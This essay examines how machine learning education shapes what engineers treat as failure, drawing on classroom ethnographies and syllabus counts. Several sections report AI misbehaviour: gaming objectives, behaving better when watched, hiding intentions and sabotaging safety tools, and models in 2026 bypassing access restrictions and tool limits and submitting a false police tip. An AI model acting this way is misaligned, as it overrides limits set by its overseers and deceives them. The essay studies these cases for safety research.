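# How machine learning training shapes what engineers treat as a safety problem

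## What engineers are trained to count as a failure

In machine learning, people build a program by giving it examples and letting a procedure find the pattern, instead of writing the rules by hand. Most practitioners, including engineers, data scientists and researchers, learn the work through courses, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to compare models), competitions and their first months at a company. Along with techniques, they pick up a sense of which failures deserve attention. Anthropologists call this learned habit of noticing what one's profession treats as relevant "professional vision".

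Some researchers think the most serious failures of AI will be failures of alignment, in which a system competently pursues something its designers or users did not intend. Engineers' training might prepare them to notice such failures, or it might draw their attention elsewhere. One reason to suspect the latter is what someone who has just learned to build a model counts as a failure.

### An ordinary student project

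Suppose a student receives 50,000 patients' messages to a clinic. A nurse has marked each one urgent or routine, and the assignment is to build a model that does the marking automatically. The student sets aside 10,000 messages as a held-out test and trains the model only on the other 40,000. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its answers closer to the nurse's. The student then runs the trained model on the 10,000 test messages and scores it with a metric. The usual first choice is accuracy, the share of answers that are right.

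Suppose a student's first attempt gets 99.9% on the training messages and 91% on the test. She has learned to recognise that gap as overfitting, which means the model has memorised quirks of the training messages that do not carry over to new ones. She tries a simpler model and gets 94%, then cleans up the text and gets 97%. If the class ranks scores on a public leaderboard, she can see how far 97% is from the top. She hands in the project when her test score stops rising.

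A lot of this routine is good. The held-out test keeps people from fooling themselves, and a student who has been caught out by overfitting will probably distrust impressive demonstrations for years. But she found every one of her failures by looking at a number, and that number depended on assumptions built into the assignment: that the nurse's labels are right, that accuracy is worth maximising, that next year's messages will resemble these, and that the clinic ought to sort messages this way at all. She may question these assumptions, and some teachers ask students to, but doing so does not change the score. After a dozen such projects, "the model failed" and "the model scored low" might well come to mean nearly the same thing to her.

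### Three things people call a safety problem

People who say a model has a safety problem may mean a performance fault, a failure that shows up as a worse score. For example, the clinic's model misreads messages full of typing errors, or it overfits. The student project is good practice at finding such faults.

They may instead mean social harm, which is damage to people from how a system is built or used, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Some of this harm can occur even when the overall score is good. Suppose 500 of the test messages come from patients writing in a second language, and the model gets 50 of those wrong and makes another 50 mistakes on the remaining 9,500. Accuracy is 99.0%, but the error rate is 10% for second-language writers and about 0.5% for everyone else. A student who thinks of splitting the score by group will find this gap, but splitting the score can't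 reveal harm done during data collection. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Accuracy improved, but a class action followed over the exposure of subscribers' private records. Companies tend to call their work on fairness, privacy, transparency and related harms "responsible AI".

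An alignment failure is another kind of failure, and a model that only sorts messages is too simple to show one. Suppose the clinic instead has an agent, a system that takes actions, and tells it to keep the number of unanswered urgent messages at zero. If the agent relabels the urgent messages as routine, it meets the only target it was given, but the messages are still unanswered.

The categories overlap, since a patient whose urgent message disappears is harmed whatever the cause, but they are not the same. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that safety engineers worry about hazards from systems that meet their specification, and concludes that alignment is neither enough for safety nor a subset of it. For example, the clinic's managers could want something dangerous, and an agent could do exactly what they wanted.

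Researchers disagree about how much of this should be called "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broadest definition, which includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked but still treat bias or privacy as marginal. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which uses language models to sort research papers by topic, puts social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper studies it mainly as a problem of the most advanced systems. The paper acknowledges that its finding that research on race falls under ethics follows partly from this sorting rule. Counts of practitioners who "work on safety" or "care about safety" can likewise change a good deal depending on how the question defines safety.

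### Two models, 10,000 cases

Even if we consider only performance faults, the model with the better score can do more damage. Suppose two students submit models for the clinic. A grave error marks an urgent message as routine, while an ordinary error marks a routine message as urgent and wastes a nurse's time. We can count a grave error as 1,000 units of damage and an ordinary one as 1.

| | Errors in 10,000 | Grave | Ordinary | Accuracy | Damage |
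|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 20 | 80 | 99.0% | 20 × 1,000 + 80 = 20,080 |
| Model B | 150 | 2 | 148 | 98.5% | 2 × 1,000 + 148 = 2,148 |

Model A is more accurate but does more than nine times the damage. B would still do less damage if the figure of 1,000 were much smaller. If a grave error does *c* times as much damage as an ordinary one, A's total is 20*c* + 80 and B's is 2*c* + 148, so B is the better model whenever *c* is above 68/18, or about 3.8. B is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed emergency is at least four times as bad as a false alarm.

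The fix is to weight each kind of error by the harm it does and rank the models by total harm. Practitioners have long had tools for this, and a decent course will mention that accuracy misleads when one kind of case is rare. If only 400 of the 10,000 messages are urgent, a model that marks every message routine is 96% accurate. So a score-centred education does give people some means of handling grave errors. But the data doesn't record how much harm each kind of error does, so the student would have to ask the clinic.

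Cost-weighting does not help, however, with a failure that is absent from the test data. The metric multiplies the weight of each kind of error by the number of times it occurred, so an error that never occurred adds zero, however large its weight. Yet by the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero occurrences in 10,000 cases are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. Three grave errors would come to 3,000 units, more than all of model B's measured damage. This bound on the rate holds only while new cases come from the same source as the test cases. If the clinic opens a children's ward, the test gives no bound for the children's messages.

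The metric also doesn't help with a system that behaves well because it is being tested. Using a held-out test to predict later behaviour assumes that the system acts the same way in both settings. That assumption is safe enough for the message sorter, which gives the same answer whenever it gets the same message. But a modern language model can pick up cues about its situation. According to Upstox, a brokerage's news site, the AI company Anthropic described a "moderate effect" of this kind in its report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied more with safety expectations once it suspected that it was under scrutiny. Anthropic added that, given its other methods of checking, it did not think this was hiding important alignment problems in that model. That may be right, but it depends on a judgement about those other methods that no reweighting of the test score could provide.

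The opposite mistake is also possible. In September 2026, Anthropic examined a set of cybersecurity incidents and found that Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was operating on the real internet. Anthropic also found what it called recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

### Stating the problem in practitioners' terms

The best-known attempt to describe such failures in words that practitioners already used is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which discusses "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the 2016 paper turned the existential-risk concerns of philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. Amodei and his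 colleagues thought that talk of superintelligent agents invited imprecise speculation, and that one could discuss accidents productively without it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the designer's work went wrong, and illustrates each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. First, the designer may have written down the wrong objective. The robot might then knock over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). Second, the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. For example, the robot should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but it cannot ask the office staff about every object. Third, the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong, as when the robot experiments with a wet mop in an electrical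 socket, or applies habits learned in the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

To a practitioner, the obvious response is to add a penalty to the score for breaking the vase, the same cost-weighting as in the clinic example. But Amodei and colleagues noted that nobody can list everything a robot might damage. They considered penalising all change, measured as the distance between the room's present and starting states, but the robot would then also resist changes that other people make. They also considered comparing the room with how it would look had the robot done nothing, but doing nothing is hardly passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. They offered these as research directions and did not claim to have a solution.

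The paper also reported that earlier research included a sizeable body of work on safe exploration and on changes between training and use, but much less on wrong objectives. This is roughly what one would expect if practitioners notice the failures that look most like a bad score, though the paper suggests a simpler reason: an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way, and few agents had been that sophisticated.

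Three terms for alignment failures have since become common. Specification gaming is roughly what the 2016 paper called reward hacking. The system meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose, as the clinic's agent does when it relabels its urgent messages.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the training objective is right. Two goals lead to the same behaviour during training, and the system learns the wrong one. For example, an assistant might be trained to book each patient the earliest appointment, in a year when the earliest appointment is always at the main building. When a second building opens with shorter waits, the assistant keeps booking the main building as skilfully as before. This differs from an ordinary performance fault, where the system performs badly because the cases are unfamiliar.

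Behaviour is deceptive when it gives people a false picture of what the system has done or would do. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog include agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Specification gaming may lead to deceptive behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes Anthropic's November 2025 research on reward hacking, in which an experimental model trained in real coding environments began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools without being trained to do either.

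### A report from October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is useful because cases outside the laboratory are still fairly few. It describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites during tests and the company's own work. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of their browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

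Most of this was what Anthropic calls "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the definition, in which a model that cannot complete a task as given "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This is similar to specification gaming, because the model pursues the literal task but bypasses a restriction that is part of the task's purpose.

A model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Whoever wrote the instructions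 had listed several harms to avoid and missed one. Anthropic's view is that the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the tip was false but not deceptive in the sense above.

What the training pipeline teaches engineers to look for would matter a good deal here, because some of these runs would probably have been scored as successes if judged on finishing the task. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that most of the cases came to light because Anthropic began reading transcripts, the records of what its models had done, in July 2026. Rijo also notes that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders cannot tell how common the behaviour is.

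One practitioner could read the report and see a model that follows instructions unreliably. Another could see a social harm to the police and the bereaved families. A third could see a system that pursued its task past limits any person would have understood. A more modest reading is that Anthropic left a gap in its instructions and an open connection to the internet, and should run tests more carefully. Anthropic's response fits more than one of these readings, since it is changing how it trains its models and has cut live internet access for its internal evaluations.

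Raji and Dobbe would have some sympathy with the deflationary reading. They compared three of the 2016 paper's categories with real accidents, including the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. The car's software had not identified her as a pedestrian, but US accident investigators attributed the crash to Uber's "inadequate safety culture", in which managers could review their test drivers' behaviour but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe conclude that a vocabulary built around the designer's intentions leaves out both careless organisations and designers whose intentions are themselves the problem. Their cases predate today's agents, so they are weak evidence of how often a system's own pursuit of a goal will be the main cause.

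### Four explanations for inattention

Surveys of researchers' worries can show how many practitioners give alignment little attention, but the same answer may have at least four explanations.

One explanation is that training teaches engineers to look for low scores, so they overlook failures that don't produce one. This is worth taking seriously because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe, a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which research they respect. If training is responsible, newcomers should start out much like other people and change during their training, and a different course should produce different habits. The most convincing evidence would come from randomly assigning students to two versions of a course, then giving them all the same agent transcript and asking them to list everything wrong with it.

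Self-selection could produce the same graduates without any effect from training. People who like well-posed problems with clear scores may choose machine learning, while people who worry about where the technology is heading choose something else. In an invented example, 20% of final-year machine learning students mention alignment when asked about risks, compared with 40% of students in other sciences. Either explanation fits that gap. A first-week figure of 40% for the machine learning students would suggest that training had an effect, while a figure of 20% would not. But even a fall from 40% to 20% could occur because worried students dropped out, so researchers have to follow individual students and not just compare averages.

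Workplace incentives are another possible cause, since a practitioner may see the problem but have no time, authority or reward for acting on it. Uber's managers had the tools to check on their drivers, so something else stopped them, although that case concerns road safety and not alignment. An incentive effect shows up as a gap between what people say in confidence and what they raise in meetings, or as a change in their behaviour soon after they move to another employer. Questionnaires are poor at detecting this, and ethnography, in which a researcher spends long periods observing or taking part in a group's work, is more likely to succeed.

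Finally, a practitioner may know the arguments and disagree with them, thinking the risk small, distant, or better left to specialists. Someone who ignored reward hacking in 2016 may have been responding sensibly to the systems of the day. Practitioners who disagree should be able to state the opposing case fairly, give the risk attention in proportion to their estimate of it, and revise that estimate when the evidence changes. Anyone who objected that nobody had seen such behaviour outside a toy example has reason to reconsider after October 2026.

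Training and reasoned disagreement are probably the hardest pair of explanations to separate, because training also teaches people what counts as a good reason. A practitioner who has learned to trust only measured failures will find arguments about unmeasured ones weak, and will be able to explain why. A study could test noticing and judging separately by showing people the transcript without comment, recording what they pick out, and then pointing to the alignment failure and asking how much it matters. Missing the failure but calling it serious once it is pointed out would support the training explanation, while spotting it at once and thinking it unimportant would support disagreement. Collecting the answers anonymously would help show whether incentives affect what people admit.

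Most research on how practitioners learn concerns ethics, fairness or general practice rather than alignment. Its results apply to alignment only if people who have learned to overlook one kind of unscored failure also overlook the other. It is unclear whether they do, because a badly specified objective is the kind of technical mistake that practitioners enjoy looking for, and it may hold their interest in a way that discrimination or privacy does not.

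## Watching students learn: fieldwork in classrooms

Researchers can find out what training teaches people to notice by sitting in on the training. The anthropologist Charles Goodwin, who introduced the term "professional vision", did this with archaeologists. In *Professional Vision* (1994), he writes that a farmer looking at a patch of dirt sees soil that will suit certain crops, while an archaeologist sees stains that may be traces of earlier human activity.

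### Learning to see dirt

Goodwin filmed students at an archaeological field school in the United States. The students had to use a form with set categories to describe the colour, texture and consistency of the dirt they dug up. To find the colour, a student took some dirt on a trowel, wetted it and held it under the holes in a Munsell chart, a standard book of colour patches. Matching the colours was hard because the patches are glossy, unlike dirt, and many samples fall between two patches. Two students looking at the same dirt could disagree. Once they had settled on a code, the record usually didn't show their doubts.

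Archaeologists also mark what they want others to see. When one thinks she has found the stain left by a rotted post, she draws a line around it with her trowel, which makes it much easier for her colleagues to see a post there too. Teachers also correct how students look at things. Goodwin recorded a professor who asked a student to take measurements for a map and told her she was wrong before she had said a number, because the professor could see that the student had moved her tape measure to the wrong place.

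Labels in machine learning work much like the colour codes. A message to the clinic enters the dataset as "urgent" or "routine" even if two nurses would have disagreed about it, and a student who scores her model against that label never learns that the choice was debatable.

The student has not necessarily had a bad education. Goodwin also studied the 1992 trial of four police officers charged with beating the motorist Rodney King, in which each side used the same video to show the jury a different event. He warned against dismissing this as lawyers' trickery, because he thought all seeing depends on the practices of some community. If he is right, every professional training is selective, so the complaint against machine learning courses has to be that they leave out failures practitioners will later need to see.

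### Eight dots on a graph

In *Data Vision*, Passi and Jackson (2020) applied Goodwin's idea to a machine learning classroom. In autumn 2014, one of them spent four months studying a graduate class of about 80 students at a US East Coast university while enrolled in it. In spring 2015 they also took part in three two-hour workshops, each with nine to thirteen people, on using computers to analyse literary texts.

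The lesson they describe in most detail is about clustering, which means sorting items into groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble anything outside the group. The instructor showed a picture of some dots and asked how many clusters the students saw. Most said three. He had expected this, and showed a second picture with those three clusters marked. Then he said he didn't know how many there were: "I haven't even told you what the similarity measure is." The students had all assumed Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which counts dots close together on the screen as alike. He showed them other possible groupings, including two different ways of making two clusters.

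The choice of measure can change how a clustering algorithm groups data. Suppose the clinic wants to group three patients by age and temperature: a 30-year-old at 37°C, a 32-year-old at 40°C, and a 40-year-old at 37°C. If age is in years, the straight-line distance from the 30-year-old to the 32-year-old is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6, and the distance to the 40-year-old is 10. The algorithm will pair the healthy 30-year-old with the feverish 32-year-old. If age is in decades, those distances become about 3.0 and 1.0, and the algorithm pairs the two patients without a fever. The clinic can't tell from the data which grouping is right, because that depends on what it wants the groups for.

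Having made his point, the instructor told the class that a clustering algorithm puts closer points together. They hadn't yet defined similarity exactly, he said, but it was intuitive. He then taught a particular algorithm, which takes a cluster, finds the cluster most similar to it and merges the two. The similarity of two clusters is that of their most similar members. In terms of distance, the gap between clusters *X* and *Y* is

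*d*(*X*, *Y*) = the smallest distance between any dot in *X* and any dot in *Y*.

The instructor drew eight dots and treated each as a cluster. The class judged by eye that dot 2 was nearest to dot 1, so they merged those two. They then merged dots 3 and 4, and made two more pairs from the other four dots. To decide which pair to merge with dots 1 and 2, the students compared the shortest gaps between that pair and each of the others, which were the distances from dot 2 to dots 4, 5 and 7. Dot 5 was closest, so its pair joined dots 1 and 2. The two remaining pairs merged with each other, and a final merger put all eight dots in one cluster. The instructor told the students that they had now applied the algorithm.

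Passi and Jackson read this mainly as training in routine and abstraction. The students learned a fixed series of steps and practised it on unlabelled dots. They didn't ask what the dots stood for, and nobody told them. This is probably the most important detail in the study for anyone who worries that training narrows attention.

But the start of the lesson suggests that courses teach more than score-chasing. The instructor had planned an unscored exercise to catch graduate students relying on a similarity measure that nobody had given them. It taught a kind of judgement fairly close to what someone needs to spot a badly specified objective. A student who has learned to ask "similar in what respect?" may be readier to ask what exactly the clinic told its agent to minimise.

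This example is limited evidence. Clustering usually has no right answers to score against, so one would expect a good teacher to discuss assumptions, and a week on labelled images might look quite different. The class also returned to straight-line distance immediately after the instructor had questioned it. The students learned to question a choice within the method, but nobody raised the purpose of the grouping.

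Passi and Jackson also saw beginners in the class make mistakes such as testing a model on part of its own training data and confusing correlation with causation. The first mistake defeats the purpose of a held-out test, and a trained practitioner would be embarrassed to make it. Courses do seem to make students good at spotting performance faults.

### Looking for speech in Gothic novels

The workshops went less smoothly. The group chose 131 English Gothic novels, largely because they were easy to get, and decided to extract everything the characters say. Their script split each text at every quotation mark, and they expected every other piece to be speech. In the first novel they tried, it found only one mark. The students thought the script had failed, but when they opened the novel they saw that it had no quotation marks and that the one the script had found was a scanning error. Some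 authors marked speech with dashes instead, but dashes also marked unfinished sentences, so the students stuck to quotation marks to keep things simple.

The students then ran the script on all the novels, and almost half had an odd number of sections. Some students thought this was wrong because quotation marks come in pairs, but they had confused the number of cuts with the number of sections. The script cuts a text with *n* quotation marks into *n* + 1 sections, so a properly punctuated novel should give an odd number. The suspicious novels were the ones with an even number, and when the students checked a few, they found more scanning errors and quirks of style. They did not have a reliable script by the end of the session.

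Even the corrected check would miss many errors. A novel that marks all its speech with dashes has no quotation marks, so it should come out as 0 + 1 = 1 section. Because 1 is odd, the novel passes, although the script has missed every line of dialogue. The students could discover such errors only by opening the files and reading them. Anthropic found most of its models' unintended actions in 2026 in a similar way, by reading transcripts.

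Passi and Jackson conclude that data analysis is like chess, where a player has to know the rules, but the rules don't tell her what to do in a particular game. This seems right, but the contrast between their two settings doesn't show that machine learning courses teach less judgement than humanities workshops. The groups differed in size and purpose, and the machine learning students may well have struggled with messy data in their own projects.

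Fieldwork like this is good for showing how a norm passes from teacher to student, because the researcher is in the room when it happens. A questionnaire would probably have missed that nobody asked about the dots. But a researcher can attend only a few courses, so fieldwork can't establish how common a norm is. Counts of course content are better for that. Four months in a classroom also can't show whether a habit lasts. Passi and Jackson call the classroom only one step in the making of a data analyst, and they describe no teaching about alignment.

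### Efficiency and truth in Moscow

The anthropologist Ian Lowrie studied a training system in which a company had a direct say. *Learning Machines* (Lowrie, 2016) describes his twelve months of research in Moscow at the Higher School of Economics, a university, and Yandex, a web company. He conducted 75 interviews and observed classrooms, academic seminars and industry courses.

Lowrie (2023), in *Ethnography of Data Science and Algorithmic Systems*, says one of the resulting articles is about what follows when "efficiency" replaces "truth" as the standard for judging work in data science. For example, a psychologist with a theory of why people enjoy certain films wants to know whether the theory is true. Someone building a film recommender wants to know how well it predicts ratings for the computing time it uses, and can be satisfied without any view about why people enjoy the films.

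If students do absorb this standard, it could matter for alignment, because a system can perform well for the wrong reason. The clinic's booking assistant did so until the second building opened, and only someone who wondered why it kept choosing the main building would have predicted the failure. But this is an extrapolation from Lowrie's point, and many practitioners do ask why their models work, if only because a model that works for bad reasons tends to break.

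The data scientists Lowrie met said they were mainly interested in "scientific questions" about algorithms. One of them, Grigori, compared an algorithm to a recipe, which is not yet a bakery, and said you have to find things for your algorithm to do. On this view, the outside world mainly supplies data and problems. In *Algorithms and Automation*, Lowrie adds that many people who build such systems do not seem particularly concerned with whether humans can control or even understand them.

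That remark is the closest these ethnographers' reports come to the subject of alignment. But it is a general impression from the opening of an essay, and it is more about handing social and economic processes over to machines than about machines with the wrong goals. Lowrie himself doesn't oppose automation, and he thinks his fellow anthropologists have been too hasty in criticising it. The remark also doesn't show where the lack of concern came from. Grigori and his colleagues could have learned it in class, brought it with them, or considered the matter and decided that it wasn't a problem.

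The evidence is better on how students learn an employer's standards. Lowrie's *Neoliberalism as Liberation in Russian Data Science*, from Allegra Laboratory, describes how the Higher School's new computer science department invited Yandex staff onto its academic council, mainly to advise on the curriculum. The department wanted to teach "only useful and modern techniques" instead of lectures left over from the 1990s. A student there would encounter an employer's idea of what is useful well before applying for a job.

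The data scientists Lowrie studied were keen on metrics and even developed some to measure their own performance. They saw numbers as a way to fight patronage and outdated teaching. But in *Let's Think about the University*, a post on CASTAC's anthropology blog, Lowrie reports that they were well aware of how subjective and political these measurements were, and had thoughtful discussions about what good research and teaching are. People who work with metrics can evidently recognize the limits of a metric, at least when it is used to measure them.

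### "Rendering technical" in Singapore

Samantha Breslin, who took a computer science degree before becoming an anthropologist, spent the 2013–14 academic year at a university in Singapore for *The Making of Computer Scientists* (2018). She sat in on eight undergraduate courses, did some of the programming assignments and took three of the midterm exams. The courses covered computer science in general, so her evidence is about the training many practitioners receive before they specialise in machine learning.

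Breslin's main idea is "rendering technical", a term she borrows from Tania Murray Li's research on development projects in Indonesia. In Li's account, development experts redescribe a social or political situation as a set of problems they have the tools to solve, and tend to leave out whatever doesn't fit the tools. Breslin argues that computer science students learn to do the same with code. One professor compared programming to Monopoly or Scrabble, saying that players have to accept the rules during the game but can disagree with them outside it.

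Some students carried the habit beyond the classroom. Susan, a first-year student, told Breslin that programming had changed how she looked at things, and that she now analysed problems step by step instead of jumping to conclusions. This change is at least partly a gain, because careful, systematic thinking is a large part of what a safety engineer needs.

One of the first-year assignments that Breslin reproduces shows how much of a problem may be settled before the student arrives. It asks for a program that works out how an investment grows at a given rate of interest, compounded annually. The sheet specifies the name of the file, the names of the variables and the number of decimal places, and supplies this formula:

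principal × (1 − (rate/100)^(years + 1)) / (1 − rate/100)

The worksheet's formula for compound interest is wrong. At 5% a year for ten years, $1,000 should grow to 1,000 × 1.05¹⁰, or about $1,629, but the worksheet's formula gives about $1,053. A student could follow the instructions perfectly and hand in a program that would badly mislead an investor. One faulty worksheet is little evidence about a whole curriculum, and a student who knew some finance might have caught the mistake at once. But it is a small example of a specification that fails its purpose, and to notice the failure, a student has to check the formula against how compound interest actually works, which the assignment doesn't require.

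Students met similar limits when they learned to judge code. Breslin writes in CASTAC's *Cultures of Trust in Computing and Beyond* that they learned to ask whether code passed its tests, whether it followed the style guide, and how efficient it was by a mathematical estimate. They could answer these questions without knowing who would use the program or what for. She contrasts this with judging a design by how it works in the setting where people use it.

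Breslin also found that the courses taught suspicion. Professors told students to question everything, and one advised them to assume that "other coders are idiots". Engineers who distrust code until it has passed a test are surely safer than those who don't. But they are looking for coding mistakes, and an agent that relabels urgent messages as routine may contain none.

Breslin has written about this more recently but did the fieldwork in 2013–14, and Passi and Jackson did theirs only about a year later. None of the students they watched could have asked a language model to do the assignment. Students who now check a model's code instead of writing their own may be learning to look for quite different things. Neither Breslin nor Lowrie set out to study how anyone teaches alignment.

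### A course that met resistance

If ordinary courses leave out the social setting of a program, an obvious remedy is to add it. *Infrastructures of Abstraction* (Malazita and Resetar, 2019) describes an attempt called "Critical CS1", which taught introductory computer science through feminist and critical race theory. "CS1" is the usual name for a first programming course.

The attempt ran into trouble over abstraction, which in computer science means setting aside whatever information a task doesn't need. Malazita and Resetar found that abstraction was a barrier, even though it had looked like common ground because scholars in the humanities discuss it too. The habit of setting information aside made it easy to set aside the critical material as well. They report that the structure of the curriculum, the IT systems, the classroom culture and the practice of coding all worked against what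 they were trying to do. The course ended up reproducing some of the marginalising effects on students that it was meant to counter.

An instructor might spend a week on who labelled the clinic's messages and why. But if an automatic grader still checks only whether the code runs, and the next instructor still expects everyone to have covered sorting algorithms, students will soon learn that they can skip the material on labelling. On this view, students learn what matters from the training pipeline as a whole, and a single lecturer can't do much to change that. One course is weak evidence for so broad a claim, though, since another version of it might have fared better.

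Alignment might also meet less resistance than critical theory did. Malazita and Resetar were asking students to doubt abstraction itself, whereas a lecturer on reward hacking can state the problem in terms of objectives and training, as Amodei and colleagues did in 2016, and leave the way students work mostly unchanged. That would make the topic easier to add to a course, but it might encourage students to treat alignment as another well-posed exercise.

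### One researcher's account of his own training

Philip Agre completed a doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) recalls that the field's central value was formalisation, which means restating an idea in terms exact enough for a program to run. Researchers counted only working systems as results. Anyone who disliked how they had formalised planning, for instance, was welcome to formalise it differently and would get a hearing once the new program ran. But they suspected that anyone who objected to formalisation itself simply preferred vagueness.

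Agre describes a culture of craft and intuition, in which researchers admired programs for the originality of their methods rather than their scores. But they paid little attention to objections that came without a program, much as one might expect researchers today to pay little attention to objections without numbers.

Agre's account also helps distinguish the effects of training from reasoned disagreement. He explains that AI researchers used "planning" both for a specific kind of program and for almost any orderly behaviour. When a critic denied that people run their lives by planning in the specific sense, the researchers took this as a denial that human behaviour had any order, which seemed absurd. They never weighed the actual criticism because they could not understand it in their own vocabulary. Someone who has learned to use "failure" to mean a low score could have similar trouble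 understanding how a model can fail while scoring well.

His own case was fairly extreme. As a graduate student looking for an original topic, he found that every line of research led back to a few solutions that others had already worked out. He turned to non-technical fields for ideas but couldn't read their serious literature, because he tried to read every text as a description of a mechanism.

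It is hard to say how much of this MIT caused. Agre had gone to college early as a mathematics prodigy and had taken few humanities courses, so he was hardly a typical student before his training. He blamed half of the problem on his narrow schooling and half on the field, but one life is not enough evidence to check that division. *Learning computer science was hard. Unlearning computer science is harder* (Halmaghi, 2019) gives a similar account of a later computer science education. It doesn't independently confirm Breslin's idea, because Halmaghi uses her concept to interpret his own experience. Both men also criticize their training, and practitioners who are content with theirs have less reason to write this sort of memoir.

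Agre wanted to reform AI from within, through what he called a critical technical practice. According to Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, this meant treating AI as a kind of mathematised philosophy, shaped by metaphors and assumptions that could have been different. Agre began by writing down everyday episodes in a notebook in great detail, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal unit while he washed the dishes. He named the patterns he saw, and called small recurring troubles like this one "hassles". Once he had written up a few, he started noticing others without trying, and the details raised questions he hadn't been looking for. Few students on a one-semester machine learning course have as much time as Agre, who did this regularly for a couple of years, when a fellowship and later a research salary also left him time to read philosophy and literary theory.

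## What courses cover: evidence from syllabuses

Researchers read syllabuses to learn how many courses mention ethics or safety. Most of these studies count ethics content, which largely concerns social harm, so they give only indirect evidence about how much courses cover alignment. A few use categories close to alignment.

### Three figures for one university

Suppose a university teaches 200 computing courses, 20 of them on machine learning. Four of the 20 include a session on ethics, and every student has to take one of those four. One researcher could correctly report that 2% of computing courses cover AI ethics, another that 20% of machine learning courses do, and a third that 100% of students encounter it.

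The result of a syllabus study depends on which documents the researchers collect (sampling), what they count as a mention (coding), and what total they divide by. Coding is hard because session titles can be ambiguous. In a course on reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, a session called "reward design" might cover specification gaming or ways to make training faster.

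Usually two people read the syllabuses, agree on categories and talk through their disagreements. Some researchers now automate part of this. Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, had a language model score 24 US syllabuses on 20 criteria in four roles, including instructor and department chair. They checked its counts by hand. They also asked people to send in syllabuses, but received so few that most of their sample came from public websites.

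### 3,395 syllabuses from India

The largest of the recent counts is *AI Ethics Education in India* (2025), for which Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi collected the computing syllabuses they could find online from the top 100 engineering institutions in India's national rankings. Fewer than half of the institutions had published detailed course information on their websites, so the researchers also searched the web pages of staff who specialised in AI. Two of the researchers then searched the documents for AI ethics by name and for related themes such as fairness, privacy and the safety of intelligent systems.

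Of the 3,395 courses, 75 (2.21%) had substantive AI ethics content. About 60% of these spent one session on it, 20% spent two, and 13% spent a week. The other 7%, or about five courses, covered AI ethics throughout. Many of the rest were technical courses, in subjects like deep learning or robotics, with a little ethics added.

None of the 75 syllabuses described an assessment specifically on AI ethics. This fits the idea that students can ignore the topic without losing marks, but the syllabuses were vague about assessment in general. Those that mentioned it listed quizzes, projects and exams, any of which could have included a question on privacy.

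The 2.21% figure is low partly because the sample covers computing broadly, including subjects such as computer networks, where a course wouldn't be expected to discuss AI ethics. It also understates how many students encounter the topic, because each student takes many courses. If a student took 40 of the 3,395 courses at random, her chance of encountering AI ethics at least once would be 1 − (1 − 0.0221)⁴⁰, or about 59%. But students don't choose at random, and all 75 courses that covered AI ethics were at 22 universities, so some students probably encounter the topic several times while many others never do.

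### What a degree requires

Counting degree requirements gives a better measure of what students must study. For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 569 institutions, which together produced 86% of US computer science graduates in 2023. They used search engines and a language model to find the relevant pages, and people replaced the links that were wrong, about a third of the total. By April 2026 they had full requirements for 66 AI majors and 87 AI minors.

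Of the 66 majors, 77% require a machine learning course and 37.9% (25) require a course on responsible or ethical AI. Among the minors, 24.1% require the ethics course. So a student can complete most of these degrees without a course on AI ethics. But Muzny and colleagues counted only whole courses, so a major with three weeks of ethics inside its compulsory machine learning course would not count as requiring ethics. They also had no category for safety or alignment. A compulsory course on alignment would presumably have been counted under ethics or "miscellaneous", so their figures can't show how many degrees require one.

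AI majors are also a small part of how engineers are trained. More than half of the 569 institutions had no AI programme of any kind, and many practitioners take an ordinary computer science degree. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) cites two reviews of what such degrees require. Weichert and colleagues found that 33% of 250 programmes required a separate course on computing ethics. Barkhuff and Zegura, who also counted ethics taught within other courses, found that 55% of 100 US programmes required some ethics teaching. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that studies that count only separate courses miss a good deal of compulsory ethics teaching.

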